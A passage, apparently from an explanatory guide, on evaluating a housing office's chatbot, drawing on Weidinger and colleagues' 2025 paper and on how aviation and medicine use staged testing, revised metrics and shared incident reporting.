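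The 18 extra failures amount to 1.2% of conversations, or 2,400 a month. The senior manager keeps the one-point threshold and sends deadline questions to staff until the developers fix the fault. The developers make the chatbot ask for the date on the letter and reply with a calendar date. New deadline questions go into the test set, and the office reports results under both definitions for the next three months.

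*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar revision. Monitoring might reveal that AI-written code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. Developers could then add a readability test to their earlier tests of whether the code runs.

### What aviation and medicine offer

Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI testing should learn from fields that have spent decades connecting tests with real accidents. Aircraft makers use simulations before risking lives, and drug developers must complete earlier stages of testing before exposing vulnerable patients to a new drug. After approval, manufacturers and health workers must report harmful events. Such reports helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and health authorities issued a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17,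 the group most affected.

These fields also revise what they measure. Car safety originally meant preventing driver error. It later included protecting occupants in a crash, and in Europe it now also covers pedestrians and cyclists. Results from real use can also change the tests. For example, racial differences in reported failures of medical devices contributed to US guidance on who should take part in trials.

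The housing office could copy the staged approach. For the first 2,000 conversations, staff could approve every reply before the tenant sees it, which would take about 100 hours at three minutes per conversation. The office could then open the chatbot to a tenth of tenants, and later to everyone. The first stage would expose common faults, but it could not replace the targeted tests. If one conversation in 1,000 contained harmful advice, staff would see only about two cases.

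Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. People sometimes use medicines for purposes that nobody tested, but developers often design generative AI to be open-ended, which makes it much harder to say what a test should cover. The same input can also produce different outputs. People may form relationships with a chatbot that change over months, which a short trial would miss. For example, a tenant who has had fifty good answers from the chatbot may stop reading the office's letters.

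Evidence about a chatbot also goes out of date faster than evidence about a drug, because a supplier can replace the model overnight, whereas a drug company cannot alter pills a patient already has. The office can slow this down by requiring the supplier, in its contract, to keep the tested version available and give notice before withdrawing it.

Medicine and aviation also rely on institutions that collect reports from across the whole field, and these cost money. Suppose that once in a million conversations, a chatbot gives advice that could kill someone. One housing office would see this about once every five months and might take it for a freak event. Twenty offices of the same size using the same system would together see four cases a month, but they would recognise the pattern only if they reported incidents to one another in the same form.
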